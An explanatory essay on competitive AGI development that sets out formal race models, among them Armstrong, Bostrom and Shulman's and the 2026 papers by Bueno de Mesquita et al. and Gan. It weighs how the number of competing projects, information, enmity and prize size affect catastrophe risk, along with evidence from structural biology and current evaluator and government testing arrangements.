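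Outside evaluators now see more of the evidence. After Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged access in September, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

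An evaluator that works with two companies could reduce the errors in each company's judgement, and may notice a danger that one of them has missed. However, if both companies rely on the same evaluator, they may also share its mistakes. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each company to embed several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Those disclosures would preserve some of the information that a single verdict would leave out.

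Even a well-informed evaluator can't necessarily stop a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that the two have close social ties. The social ties could make METR's judgement less independent, but the revocable authority would limit even a perfect evaluator. These arrangements pool some of the evidence but leave the decision with the developer.

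Governments have not taken over the decision either. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can let the government see a frontier model first, as much as 30 days ahead of any other trusted partner. The order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The government's small testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute was reportedly not going to receive new OpenAI and Anthropic models for testing, Kelly (2026) wrote in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

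A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers could generally deploy a model only after following the agency's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days to review it, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline. The agency would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Because the review would come just before deployment, each developer would still decide whether to train a system.

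## The first model of the race and what it says about numbers

The unilateralist's curse does harm even if every project wants only what is best for the world, but real projects also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of projects that can give up safety to finish first. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published it as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. More projects mean more danger in two of the model's three versions, but in the third an additional project can make the race safer, which the usual summary of the paper leaves out.

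### The rules of the race

N projects compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. The model draws c at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each project then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety costs speed, so a project's score is

c − s,

and the project with the highest score finishes first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a project with a capability of 0.9 and full safety scores −0.1. It loses to a project with a capability of 0.5 that settles for a safety of 0.4 and scores 0.1, and the world then faces a 60% chance of disaster.

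The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions gains a project 1 point. If μ is 0.5, 1 point is enough to overtake any rival that keeps full precautions, but if μ is 10, it usually isn't.

A project's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another project wins safely. Here e is "enmity", or how much a project minds a rival's success. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds AGI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity can be high not only because of rivalry but also because the technology shifts a lot of power, which makes losing worse. States are unlikely to cut many corners on a new fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, since the loser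 is only slightly worse off.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium of this race. They imagine projects reaching it gradually, as one project cuts its precautions a little, the others respond, and so on until no project would gain from cutting further. How far precautions fall depends on what the projects know about one another.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no project knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work.

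All the projects are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/N. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, because the project can expect s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival does. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × es/μ. The cost is that the project's own system becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the project wins, so on average it is ε/N. In equilibrium the two are equal:

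es/μ = 1/N, and so s = μ/(eN).

Total risk is 1 − μ/(eN) if μ is below eN, and zero otherwise. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two projects, 67% for three, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

In this model, more rivals make each project less careful because a project's own precautions matter only if it wins. A cut in precautions raises its chance of winning by the same amount, ε/μ, whatever N is. But a project with nine rivals wins only a tenth of the time, so its carelessness can harm it only that often.

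Once there is some risk, adding a project to the existing N raises it by μ/(eN(N + 1)). In the example, that is 17 percentage points for the third project and about 3 for the sixth. But the first few rivals may add no risk. If μ is 3 and e is 1, three projects can race without any risk, and a fourth raises the risk to 25%.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

If capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the two strongest projects. Call the gap Δ, and suppose the leader chooses a safety of s. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader is secure as long as letting it win is at least as attractive, which requires

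s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, it chooses a safety of 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, total risk is

1 − μ/(e(N + 1)) if μ is below e, and

1 − μ/(e(N + 1)) + (μ − e)^(N+1)/(e(N + 1)μ^N) otherwise.

With μ and e equal to 1, this is 67% for two projects and 83% for five. Additional projects raise the risk by narrowing the gap between the best two. That gap averages μ/(N + 1), so it shrinks from a third with two projects to a sixth with five.

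### When each project knows only its own strength

Now suppose each project knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong project expects to win, so it has a lot to lose from a dangerous system, while a weak one expects to lose unless it takes risks with safety.

A project with capability c beats all the others with probability (c/μ)^(N−1), provided that stronger projects always have higher scores. Balancing the benefit and cost of a small cut, as before, gives

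es(N − 1) = c(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line, s = c/K, where K = 1 + e(N − 1). Any project with a capability of K or more chooses full safety. Total risk is

1 − μN/((N + 1)K) if μ is below K, and

K^N/((N + 1)μ^N) otherwise.

The table compares the three versions at an enmity of 0.5.

| What projects know | Two projects, μ = 1 | Five projects, μ = 1 | Two projects, μ = 5 | Five projects, μ = 5 |
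|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

With private information, going from two projects to five raises the risk if μ is 1 and lowers it if μ is 5. More rivals make a project of any given strength less careful, because K rises from 1.5 to 3. But they also tend to make the winner stronger, since the best of five random draws is usually higher than the best of two, and stronger projects are more careful.

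When μ is 1, no project is strong enough to choose full safety. The winner's average capability rises from 0.67 with two projects to 0.83 with five, which is far too little to make up for the doubling of K. When μ is 5, a disaster can happen only if every project is weak. With two projects, the chance that the stronger one falls below 1.5 is 9%, and the average risk in those cases is a third, which gives a total risk of 3%. With five, the chance that the strongest falls below 3 is 8%, and the average risk in those cases is only a sixth, because the winner's capability tends to be just below 3, the level at which it would take full precautions.

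The three additional projects help only when the risk is already low. For an enmity of 0.5, the risk is the same with two projects as with five, about 5%, when μ is about 3.8. The benefit also disappears if enough more projects join. At μ = 5, the risk is lowest with four projects, but it is 4.8% with eight and 17% with ten, because K keeps rising and eventually even the strongest projects cut corners.

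Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more knowledge about capabilities generally means more danger. Ignorance is the safest condition in their model, but they noted that public information can be safer than private information. The table shows that it is safer when μ is 1 and more dangerous when μ is 5. As capability becomes more important, the risk under private information falls quickly, because the winner is weak only if all N projects are weak. The risk under public information falls slowly, because a close race needs only two strong projects of similar capability.

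### Reducing enmity

When nobody knows who is ahead, enmity and the number of projects affect the risk only through their product, eN. Ten projects with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 1. Someone who can't prevent new projects from starting could therefore try to lower enmity, so that losing matters less to every project. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

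Sharing the prize would work too. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to the model under which the winner donates a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. If d is how bad the projects consider such a donation on the same scale as enmity, the pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the winner gives away half its profits and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. With public information and μ = 1, the risk then falls from 67% to 49% for two projects, and from 83% to 73% for five.

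Bova and colleagues found that projects would often gain from joining the pledge, especially when the race is most dangerous. In their design, however, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each additional project could block it by refusing. They acknowledge that a company powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might not pay.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The reversal is possible because the model uses the winner-only rule, under which the losers' systems never endanger anyone. In the private-information case with μ = 5, total risk is 3.0% with two projects and 1.3% with five. If the losers also finished their systems, at the safety levels they chose for the race, and each system could independently cause a disaster, total risk would be 28% with two projects and 83% with five. The main source of danger would then be the weak projects, which are harmless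 under the winner-only rule because they lose.

This calculation holds the projects' choices fixed, but the projects might also become less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied two states whose overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Part of the benefit of a state's precautions then comes only if its rival wins, and the state values a good outcome less or not at all in that case, so it takes fewer precautions. The risk rises from 50% when only the winner's safety counts to 75% when both states' safety counts equally, if nobody knows any capabilities, μ and e are both 1, and the higher score always wins.

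The model also treats all the projects as alike, with the same enmity and the same chance of being strong. But a real newcomer's effect on the risk depends on its position in the race. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5, and the two existing projects have capabilities of 1 and 0.7. The gap of 0.3 gives a risk of 40%. A newcomer with a capability of 0.5 leaves the risk unchanged. One with 0.9 narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises the risk to 80%. One with 1.5 is so far ahead that it takes full safety precautions, and the risk falls to zero. Random newcomers raise the risk on average because they are more likely to narrow the gap between the top two projects than to open a large one.

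*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a race between a technology leader and a laggard, also suggests that distant rivals matter less. If the laggard is not very capable, or if the two are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

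Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of projects, N, before the race begins. In reality, a newcomer might discourage someone else from starting, and closing a project might make room for another. The effect of founding a sixth project is therefore not necessarily the difference in risk between five projects and six, because the field may not stay at six.

Nor does a newcomer in the model bring any knowledge about safety. It is easy to add some. Suppose a new project publishes a method that makes precautions cheaper for everyone, so that full safety costs k points of score instead of 1. When nobody knows who is ahead, each project's safety becomes μ/(keN), and the newcomer lowers the total risk if

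k < N/(N + 1).

A third project would have to reduce what teams must give up for safety by more than a third to offset the pressure it adds, and a sixth project by more than a sixth. This supports the commenter in the 2009 debate who thought that a newcomer's harm shrinks as the field grows while its contribution to safety does not. But a project can offset the added pressure this way only if its safety method doesn't also intensify the race in some other way.

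Finally, any project in the model can make its system perfectly safe by going slowly enough. A lone project would do this because it has nobody to beat, so all of the danger comes from racing. If alignment could fail despite every precaution, the total risk would be higher. For example, if a fully careful project still had a 20% chance of disaster, the total in the first example would be 20% for one project, 60% for two and 84% for five. Racing would then account for a smaller share of the total, though the second project would still add 40 percentage points.

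### When a lead is less decisive

In the original model the project with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In real research a weaker team may get lucky. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the two-project version so that a lead only improves the odds. If the projects' scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first one wins is

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the original model returns.

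Less decisive races are usually safer, because a project that gives up safety improves its odds of winning by less. If m is close enough to zero, both projects take full precautions.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6, and more dangerous above that. Projects that learn they are far apart compete less, while projects that learn they are close cut their safety sharply. As the race becomes less decisive, close rivals quickly become more careful, because neither can ensure a win by cutting safety a little more. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak projects that gamble without knowing how strong their rival is, and their behaviour improves more slowly. The difference between public and private information also disappears at the other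 extreme, where the higher score always wins and the original formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The space race shows the danger of openness. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then launched its own satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December.

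These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety. Building a thousand missiles shows that a government was frightened, but not that it made each missile less carefully. The atomic bomb is a closer match. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily and carried out the first test. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but scientists had calculated before the test that this was very unlikely, so it is debatable how much safety they gave up.

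The published analysis covers only two competitors, but extending the contest to more suggests that numbers matter less when a lead is less decisive. Suppose N projects are equally capable, each has an enmity of 1, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to exp(m × score). In equilibrium each chooses a safety of

s = N/(m(N − 1)),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. At m = 2 the risk is zero with two projects and 37.5% with five, and it never exceeds 50% however many join. In the original model without information, by contrast, the risk approaches 100% as the field grows. The reason is that a project with little chance of winning gains little from a small cut when luck plays a large part, so the benefit of carelessness shrinks along with its cost.

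### Evidence from structural biology

All of these results assume that a close rival tempts a project to be less careful. A later model by Polborn reaches the opposite result, so we need evidence of how people behave in real races. No AGI race has been completed, but that evidence can come from the thousands of completed races in science.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A biologist who spends longer on a structure can usually make it more accurate, but another team may publish first. The field is unusually good for measuring the effect of competition because scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure's quality objectively. The scores measure how detailed the experimental data are, how well the structure fits them, and how many of its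 angles are physically implausible.

In Hill and Stein's model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, the number of competitors depends on the prize. Important proteins attract more teams, and the threat of losing makes each team rush. To test this, they took 20,434 newly discovered protein structures and predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts known before anyone had solved it. They counted a race when one team published its structure after a rival had deposited the same or a very similar one. About 7% of the structures were in a race.

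Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of more than 60%. Scientists finished the more important structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Comparing only projects by the same lead scientist reduces the quality difference to about 0.5 standard deviations. The time difference also shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The measured time excludes growing the protein crystals, which can be the slowest step, so the quality results are more reliable.

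Hill and Stein checked whether their results arose because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecules made little difference. They also compared the scientists who were competing to publish with government-funded "structural genomics" researchers, whose task was to cover a wide variety of proteins. The structural genomics researchers had less reason to fear losing a race, since only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of the others. If difficulty explained the results, their work should have worsened just as much on important proteins, but quality fell more steeply with importance among the competing scientists.

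In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were randomly led to expect more competition likewise said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together with the comparison group, this is good evidence that the fear of losing can make people less careful, even in professions that value accuracy.

The stakes in structural biology are very different from those in an AGI race. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If such a modest penalty makes scientists rush, a much larger prize might make AGI developers rush more. But AGI developers also have a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it could kill them, while a biologist does not risk dying from a poor protein structure. Mistakes in protein structures can also be repaired. Later teams recover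 most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Their study is also better evidence about the effect of rivalry than about the effect of the number of rivals. It compares projects that are more likely to face a competitor with projects that are less likely to, which most closely resembles going from one AGI project to two. A scientist who already fears one rival may or may not become more careless after hearing of a fifth.

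## Models in which speed and safety compete for resources

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a project gives up points on an abstract score to be safer. Real AGI projects give up computing power and researchers that they could have used to make their systems more capable. Two economics papers from 2026 model this trade-off, and in both of them danger rises with the number of projects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides the industry's existing resources among more firms, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds firms that bring their own resources.

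### Dividing a fixed pool

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, each project splits scarce resources between speed and safety. Work on speed raises a project's chance of reaching AGI first, while work on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When more projects share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

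An invented example with the same features shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI would arrive after two years on average if the whole industry spent all its resources on speed, and after four years if it spent half. A project that spends a share x on speed has a probability x of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Every project gets a payoff of −1 in a catastrophe. If the winner causes no catastrophe, it gets v and the losers get 0. The prize ratio v is what winning adds to a project's payoff, divided by what a surviving loser would lose in a catastrophe. Payoffs count about 5% less for each year of delay.

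The table shows the Nash equilibrium for a prize ratio of 2. AGI always arrives eventually in this example, so the share spent on speed equals the total risk.

| Projects | Share spent on speed | Average wait (years) | Value of AGI to each project |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 18% | 11.3 | +1.47 |
| 2 | 28% | 7.2 | +0.44 |
| 3 | 32% | 6.3 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 33% | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 34% | 5.8 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 36% | 5.5 | −0.24 |

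A lone project devotes 18% of its resources to speed only because it is impatient. If it splits into two equal halves, each half also has reason to hurry because it might lose to the other. When one of the two wins today by going faster, it would have won later anyway about half the time, so about half of its gain comes at its rival's expense. With ten projects, about nine-tenths of the gain comes at rivals' expense. Speed therefore becomes more attractive to each project as the number of projects grows, even though no project has more resources.

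Polborn, one of the three co-authors, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion using a model in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make everybody less reckless (Polborn 2025). The existence of a race therefore doesn't determine whether another project would raise or lower the risk.

### The critical market size

The last column of the table gives what AGI is worth to a project on average, before anyone knows who will win:

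v(1 − x)/N − x.

Each of the N projects has a one-in-N chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe harms every project regardless of which one causes it. In the example, the expected value of achieving AGI is positive for a project when there are up to three projects and negative when there are five or more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the sign changes the critical market size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

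Projects stay in the race because dropping out would not protect them. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". With five projects in the example, taking part is worth about −0.06 to each. A project that quit while the others carried on would be at about −0.25, because it would still face the danger from four rivals and could no longer win.

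All five would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave each of them at 0. But each would go ahead if it were the only one, because that would be worth about +0.42. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, not the stag hunt that Krueger described, so a promise by the others to stop would not be enough to make any of them stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite a negative expected return. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where people expect the threat of a shared catastrophe to restrain everyone. Deterrence works by making an attack worse for the attacker than restraint, but a project that holds back in the AGI race may still suffer the same catastrophe, caused by a rival.

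This could explain why the leaders of some AI companies warn about existential risk and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on AGI. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But the behaviour isn't strong evidence for the model, because leaders might behave the same way if they believed that their own company was unusually careful and that AGI would be good for the world if their company won the race.

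### More resources for each project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every project more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives if the market is below the critical size, but raises that risk if the market is above it.

The invented example has the same property. In equilibrium, each project chooses x so that

v − 2(1 + v)x = U,

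where U is the value of the race to a project, discounted for the time it takes. The left-hand side is what the project gains from a little more speed, after allowing for the harm to its own safety. The right-hand side is what it gives up, because an earlier finish brings the race to an end. More resources for everybody shorten the wait, which makes U larger if it is positive and more negative if it is negative. A project in a race worth having then has more to lose by ending it with a hasty system, so it spends a larger share on safety. If the race is worth less than nothing, waiting mostly means waiting for someone else's catastrophe, and the project puts more into finishing first.

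At the critical size, U is zero, so x = v/(2 + 2v). Setting the average value of AGI to zero gives x = v/(v + N). Both equations hold only if N = v + 2, so with a prize ratio of 2, the critical size is four projects. In that case, doubling every project's resources lowers the risk from 27.9% to 26.8% with two projects, leaves it at 33.3% with four, and raises it from 36.4% to 36.9% with ten.

These changes are small, and a different assumption about how spending affects safety would give different numbers. The change of sign matters more for policy than the size, because limiting the computing power of AGI companies could make a crowded race safer but a race between two companies more dangerous. A government would need to know the prize ratio to predict which effect to expect, and nobody has measured it. Dziuda favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that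 remain.

### Computing power and the value of a month

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a later stage of development, which Gan calls the takeoff period. It starts when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each project divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes its models stronger). At what Gan calls full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

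A project that spends less on capability research takes longer, but the delay is surprisingly short. The model assumes that a project's computing power doubles every six months, so a slow project reaches the later stages with much more of it. There are also diminishing returns, since quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. If x is the share that goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts

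T(x) = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(0.5/x)) months.

Halving the share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens it from 18 months to about 22.

The danger at any moment is a hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Part of it comes from having a powerful system in use, and part from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both parts. A year of it at the 5% level leaves only about 36% of the hazard at every later level of capability. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

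1 − e^(−H).

A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

Slowing down means that each new capability arrives when people know more about safety, but also that people live longer with dangerous systems. At full speed, an additional month of delay removes about 0.11 from the cumulative hazard through knowledge and adds about 0.03 through exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, 0.083 or 8.3%, the value of a month. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would just add exposure, and even projects that cared only about safety would have no reason to slow down. The conclusion that racing is dangerous therefore depends on safety research making real progress in the extra time that a slower pace allows.

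### The hurdle for slowing down

Each project that survives the takeoff period has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. A catastrophe caused by any project wipes out all of them. The prize ratio v is Π/B, which Gan sets to 3.

A project that finishes earlier than its rivals is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. At Gan's baseline value of κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a project a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

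A project in this race accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

This is the project's hurdle, where r is the discount rate, the share of its payoff's value a project loses for each month of delay. Gan uses 3% a year, or 0.25% a month.

A common rule that sets the same research share for every project has a hurdle of r. The rule delays every project equally, so it leaves each one's chance of the prize unchanged, and someone choosing it for the whole industry would weigh the industry's entire loss in a catastrophe against what the industry loses by waiting. A project deciding for itself counts only its own loss, which is one Nth of the harm its speed does to the industry's N businesses. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard N times as much, which makes its hurdle Nr. The difference, (N − 1)r, is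 the hazard externality. It covers only the danger that AGI projects create for one another. Neither the projects' calculations nor the common rule includes anyone else's losses.

The remaining term comes from the prize. A month's head start is worth more when the contest rewards speed more strongly (a higher κ) and when there are more rivals (N − 1) to take the prize from. The fraction Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain by surviving. This share falls as projects join, because the prize stays the same while the number of businesses grows. But N − 1 rises faster than the share falls, so the whole hurdle always increases with the number of projects.

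### Results by number of projects

Projects slow down until the value of another month falls to their hurdle, which happens sooner if the hurdle is high. Gan's baseline gives these results:

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing projects | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
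| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Five | 12.5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A third project adds 22 percentage points to the total risk, a fourth adds 6, and a fifth adds none. The fifth adds none only because four projects already spend everything on capability research except the 5% that the model reserves for safety. If N is 1, the formula gives the same hurdle as the common rule, so the first rival adds most of the risk, as in several of the earlier models.

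The extreme figures are hard to take literally because projects that spend 95% on capability research have no computing power left for customers. The model allows this because it leaves customer income out of a project's payoff, but a real company needs that income to pay for its chips and would probably spend well under 95%.

The common rule is at first an almost complete halt. But computing power keeps doubling, so by the end of the 69 months that 0.06% amounts to more than three times what a racing project devotes to capability research at the start. This assumes that investors would keep paying for chips through nearly six years of slow progress. Gan also reports milder common rules, which can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. Under the best of these, every project devotes 7.7% to capability research and the probability of a catastrophe is 47%, only 6 percentage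 points less than in a race between two projects.

### The prize and the hazard externality

With three projects, the racing hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing hurdle, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. The contest makes up 94% of the difference between the two hurdles.

That percentage is largely a result of the method. Gan chose κ so that three racing projects would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. At that pace a month is worth 8.3%, and discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would need to be to produce a race this fast, but it isn't evidence that real AGI companies face such a contest.

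The effect on the probability of a catastrophe is more informative. If the prize went to a random project regardless of speed, but projects still ignored the harm they do to one another, the hurdle would fall to 0.75%, capability research to 0.33%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower the risk to 6%, so removing the contest achieves about 91% of the reduction that a common rule would.

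Now suppose that the contest remains but that every project counts all the harm its speed does to the industry, perhaps because it would have to compensate the others. Its hurdle is then

r + κ(N − 1)Π/(N(Π + NB)),

which is 2.75%. Projects spend 3.1% on capability research and the risk is 33%. Removing the contest afterwards lowers it from 33% to 6%, and this is only 39% of the original gap. The average for the two orders is 65%.

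The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A project that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including its hope of winning the prize. Removing the contest therefore lowers the hurdle by 7.5 points if projects ignore the harm to one another, and by 2.5 points if they don't. Neither force alone would make projects race at close to full speed, and quoting the 91% as the share due to the contest would be misleading.

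The split also depends on how dangerous AGI is. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, and discounting accounts for more of the reason to hurry. Removing the contest first then closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. If the risk at full speed were below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality would push three projects past a 50% research share even without a contest.

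Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, below that limit. These surveys ask about AI in general, and the risk should be higher under the rapid takeoff that the model assumes. But someone who thinks that a fast takeoff has a 10% risk can't use the model to attribute the speed of the race to the prize.

The distinction matters because different policies change different terms. A pledge to share the winner's profits, like the windfall clause, reduces Π. If the prize ratio were 1 instead of 3 and nothing else changed, three projects would spend 8.4% on capability research and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. Making companies liable for the danger they pose to others would instead change the hazard externality.

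Immediate publication could remove both. If every project published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each project's research would bring the whole industry closer to the same danger. Each project would then weigh the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner and choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, which would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also read what they published. Gan interprets the catastrophe as a loss of control, so the result leaves out the risk of criminals or terrorists misusing the published methods.

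### How far to trust the percentages

The 75% risk is an input to the model. Like the 18 months and the three companies, it comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example also assumes that strict safety reviews would cut the risk to 40%, and Gan uses that figure to calculate how effective safety research is. None of these figures is estimated from data, and Gan presents the results as an illustration. The model can show how a third project changes the risk under a given set of assumptions, but it is not evidence that three projects carry a 75% risk.

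The effect of the number of projects depends heavily on the prize ratio. With a ratio of 1, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 3.0% for two projects, 4.5% for three and 5.5% for four. In the baseline, a hurdle of 5.0% corresponds to a research share of 11%, so even four projects would race only slightly faster than two do when the ratio is 3. The strength of the contest, κ, matters about as much. Halving κ lowers the research share of three projects to 8% and the risk to 49%, while doubling it sends them to the 95% limit.

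The model also fixes the safety share at 5%. This restriction is important because computing power used to serve customers adds nothing to the projects' payoffs, so a project free to choose would move it into safety research. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25% on every project, the risk with three projects falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the projects didn't respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%.

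The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. If it became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the projects speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the benefit. A newcomer that published valuable safety research would therefore still lower the risk in this model, but by less than if the projects didn't speed up in response.

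Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Its voluntary provisions include internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. These could lead companies to put more effort into safety, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so they still have the same reasons to race.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, lets the amount of safety research vary for a single project. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous case. This comes within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cuts capability research. The result suggests that the fixed 5% makes the takeoff period look more dangerous than it has to be. Because the project has no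 rivals, the result can't show whether competing projects would choose to devote that much computing power to safety.

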